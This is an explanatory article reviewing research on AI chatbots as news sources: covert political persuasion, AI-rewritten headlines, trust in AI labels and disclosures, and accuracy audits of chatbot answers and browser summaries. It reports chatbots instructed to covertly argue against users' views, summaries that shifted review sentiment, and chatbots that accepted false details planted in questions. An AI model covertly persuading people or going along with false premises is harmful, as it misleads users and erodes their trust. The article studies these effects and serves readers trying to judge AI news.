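Everyday use gives a chatbot many more chances to influence someone than a single page does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

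Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers, compared with 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points, for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to persuasive conversations that chatbot users are free to avoid.

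One short history text had about four times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument. This may be because Shu and colleagues' participants all had to read the text and answered closely related questions straight afterwards. In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, and many participants may have rarely mentioned it.

A chatbot would have more chances to influence someone who asks it about politics every day, but the covert chatbot had instructions to oppose the user, which is a stronger push than the slant of most ordinary answers. The effect of ordinary slant on a regular news user could therefore be somewhat more or less than 1 point, but is unlikely to be near 21. If it moved the 15% of American adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes by 1 point in the same direction, national opinion would move by 0.15 points.

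### AI versions compared with the originals

A direct test of AI news summaries would give some people the original articles and others the summaries, then compare what each group believed. The closest experiments have used AI to rewrite headlines or whole articles, or to summarise product reviews.

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, had an OpenAI model tone down ten MSNBC opinion headlines and their one-line descriptions. In their first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 Republican participants trusted the new versions no more than the originals. A separate group of conservatives, who saw both versions side by side, rated the new ones slightly less biased (59 versus 63 out of 100).

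In the second experiment, the model could restructure whole sentences. It changed one headline's description of Trump's attack on the Civil Rights Act from "a license to discriminate" to a stance "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives found the restructured headlines more trustworthy and complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals didn't react against the changes.

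The second experiment used a prompt for "a conservative communication style", so this doesn't mean that neutral wording wins trust across party lines. The new headline also makes a weaker claim, since it attributes a view to someone instead of asserting it. Edge's summaries sometimes presented an author's conclusion the same way. Readers on the other side may trust such a text more because it gives them less to disagree with, whether or not it is more accurate.

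Readers sometimes think that even small edits change the facts. Feroz and Kunst had 87 conservatives compare original headlines with versions in which only single words or short phrases had changed. In 24% of judgments, participants said the rewrite had added, removed or altered a factual claim.

Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Rewrites the News*, used language models to rewrite political articles in a neutral or extreme tone and with balanced or one-sided framing, while another group read the original. An extreme tone increased negative emotions and reduced trust. Readers saw more bias in an article when it presented both sides in extreme language, perhaps because readers on each side noticed the opposing arguments more. With only 45 people per version, the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish differences below about 0.4 standard deviations from chance, so it couldn't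 show whether readers trust a neutral rewrite slightly more than the original.

The product-review experiment suggests that a summary can influence readers more than its source. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, 70 people read either reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The chatbots had changed the sentiment of 26.5% of the reviews. Product reviews differ from political articles, but some browser summaries of news were also more alarming than the originals.

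### Whether readers trust AI as a source

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about half of the American adults who used chatbots for news said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate. About a third found it hard to tell what was true. These impressions may not match the real error rate, because readers can miss a wrong figure or reject a correct one.

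Those percentages combine supporters of all parties, but an experiment on news choices shows how partisanship affects trust in AI. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with headlines based on real stories. Each post named Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a made-up outlet called "AI News" as its source, and credited a human author, AI or no one. For each pair, respondents chose the headline they trusted more and the one they would rather read.

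Respondents rated news attributed to AI as poorly as news from outlets on the opposing side, and strongly preferred outlets on their own side. This held for both divisive and less divisive issues, regardless of people's attitudes to AI or trust in the media. The researchers had expected people to prefer AI to the other side's outlets, because many associate machines with neutrality.

Zoizner and colleagues measured the effect of the label on the same content, while respondents in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall judged what AI answers said. Members of both parties in that survey gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. The two findings seem to conflict, but a reader can appreciate a balanced chatbot answer and still scroll past a headline marked "AI". Zoizner and colleagues had also described "AI News" as working without any human intervention, which is less reassuring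 than a summary of a named newspaper's article.

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes tests in ten newsrooms, where telling readers about the use of AI had both good and bad effects on trust. In the experiment by Khatiwada and colleagues, disclosure modestly raised trust, but participants also saw the original article, which may be what reassured them. If labels put readers off, a publisher that discloses its use of AI may lose readers to one that doesn't. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers in which about 9% of new articles were at least partly AI-generated, rarely with any disclosure.

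A label may also do little to reduce a message's influence on people who keep reading. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points and were equally persuasive whether the label credited AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the label, so they hadn't overlooked or dismissed it.

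Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its persuasive effect more than a simple label does. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 British policy issues with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. A notice that disclosed this aim and showed the exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 issues, by an estimated 2 points or more on each, while a simple label had only a small effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies, with 3,208 people in total, in which even a general warning helped. The warning explained that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that these models may then give biased or selective information.

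These methods are less suited to unintended slant. If a model leans left because of its training text, that lean won't appear in its instructions, and a notice displaying those instructions could falsely reassure readers.

### Why the accuracy figures differ so much

Measured error rates for AI news run from a few per cent to nearly half, largely because researchers have counted different things.

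In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published one of the most critical audits. Journalists at 22 broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. That figure includes answers with missing or misleading sources, so it is not the share of answers that were false. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

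Suzgun and colleagues reached a more favourable result in February 2026. Every day for two weeks, they wrote questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages and put them to six chatbots with web search on. Each question was about a specific detail, such as the city that would host peace talks, and had five possible answers. The chatbots answered correctly 88% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 95.6%.

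Readers normally question a chatbot without giving it five answers to choose from. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

Xia and colleagues' browser audit tested summaries instead of answers. One AI model split each summary into sentences, and a model then judged whether the article supported each sentence, contradicted it or did neither. On average, the article contradicted 2.5% of a summary's sentences and neither supported nor contradicted another 14.7%.

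| Audit | Task | Problem counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC and EBU | Answering news questions | Answers with any significant issue | 45% |
| BBC and EBU | Answering news questions | Answers with a major accuracy problem | 20% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Choosing among five answers | Wrong choices | 12% |
| Suzgun and colleagues | Answering without options | Wrong answers | About 30% |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarising an open article | Sentences the article contradicts | 2.5% |

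Much of the gap between the browser audit and the others comes from counting sentences instead of whole answers. If each sentence has a probability p of being wrong, and errors are independent, then

share of texts with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of sentences. In a sample of 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues read closely, the average length was about ten sentences. With p at 2.5% and n at 10, about 22% of summaries would contain a sentence that contradicts the article. That is close to the BBC and EBU's 20%, although the tasks and standards differed. Errors tend to cluster in the same texts, so the true share of faulty summaries is probably lower than 22%.

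The unverifiable sentences are harder to interpret because they include both correct background that the model added from elsewhere and claims it may have got wrong. Xia and colleagues found that most of the problem sentences came from loose rewording or added context.

Summarising is also an easier task, because the software doesn't have to find the article. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the chatbots' errors to retrieval, meaning that the chatbot found nothing useful or found a similar page with different details. When asked in Hindi what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, the models relied on English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%, rather than the BBC Hindi article, which gave 7%. With web search off, the chatbots got only 51% to 61% of the American and Canadian questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

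All six chatbots were least accurate in Hindi, averaging 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. Accuracy is probably lower on local news, because search engines find the BBC's site more easily than most local newspapers' sites.

The two kinds of test can rank the same company's products differently. Grok 4 answered 95% of the BBC questions correctly, but Forum AI found a factual error in 43% of Grok's answers in NewsBench. A long answer about an election contains many claims that could be wrong, while a multiple-choice question tests only one. The model versions may also have differed.

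### Neutral wording and accuracy

In the browser audit, softening slanted articles didn't seem to make summaries less accurate. Edge softened the most slanted articles, and its summaries were the most accurate, with 88.3% of sentences supported by the article, compared with 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. Accuracy was also nearly the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. In Edge, for example, it ranged from 88.0% to 88.5%.

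However, this measure covers only what a summary includes. Suppose an article gives three arguments for a housing law and three against, and the summary accurately repeats only the three in favour. Every sentence is supported, so the summary scores 100% for accuracy, although its readers would miss the arguments against the law. A full test would also count how many of the article's main points the summary includes.

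Chatbots can repeat a mistake in the question they are asked. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in real news events and asked four chatbots about the changed versions. In one question, they credited a statistic about Project 2025, a conservative policy plan, to the Heritage Foundation, although the statistic came from a different organisation. The first column below covers ordinary questions in all six languages, and the other two cover English questions with a false detail.

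| Chatbot | Ordinary questions answered correctly | False detail noticed | Altered questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. These questions had six options, so random guessing would score 17%, and GPT-5 scored barely above that. The test used only 100 altered questions per chatbot, and the researchers designed them to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes may cause fewer errors. But someone who misremembers a headline can easily make this kind of mistake, and could not detect it from a calm, balanced answer.

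Chatbots did better against deliberate propaganda in a test by NPR and NewsGuard. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that they mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. AI summaries above search results did worse.

The two test results are compatible if chatbots recognise falsehoods that others have already exposed. Fact-checkers have probably covered a well-known propaganda story, so a chatbot can find their work, but nobody has published a correction of one user's mistake about yesterday's news. The weaker result for search summaries matters because far more people see these summaries than use chatbots for news.

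### When a summary is enough

A summary of an open article is usually enough to tell what the article is about and whether to read it. It is also adequate for following a story when a small mistake would do no harm. The software already has the right page, and its summaries seldom contradict the article outright.

Readers should open the article before they repeat or act on a number, a quotation or a claim about who said something. Chatbots often get these details wrong when they find a similar page instead of the right one. They may also convert or round a figure when the exact one matters, as when one model turned 35.76 km into 40 km.

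Opinion columns and investigations are also worth reading in full, because a summary may remove the anger or urgency the writer intended. The title of PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points to another drawback for anyone who wants to understand a subject well.

A link under an answer helps only readers who open it. GPT-5 cited at least one page in 98% of its answers to the BBC questions but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, and across the six chatbots, citing sources was not significantly related to accuracy. Asking a second chatbot is a weaker check than opening the source, because two chatbots can agree on a wrong answer. Suzgun and colleagues found similar wrong answers to Hindi questions in models from all four companies.

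The wording of a question can prevent some errors. A user who asks "Why did the senator vote against the bill?" assumes that the senator did, and a chatbot may supply reasons for a vote that never happened. Asking "How did the senator vote on the bill, and why?" leaves room for a correction. For the same reason, users who want a balanced answer can leave their own opinions out of the question.

It makes sense to ask a chatbot for both sides of a disputed policy, since Americans saw answers as less slanted when models were told to be neutral. Asking for the strongest arguments on each side, with a source for each, gives the reader an answer that is easier to check than asking the chatbot to "be neutral" does. On a question of fact, such as whether crime rose last year, asking for both sides could produce false balance. The reader would do better to ask for the figures and who published them,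 then open the publisher's page.
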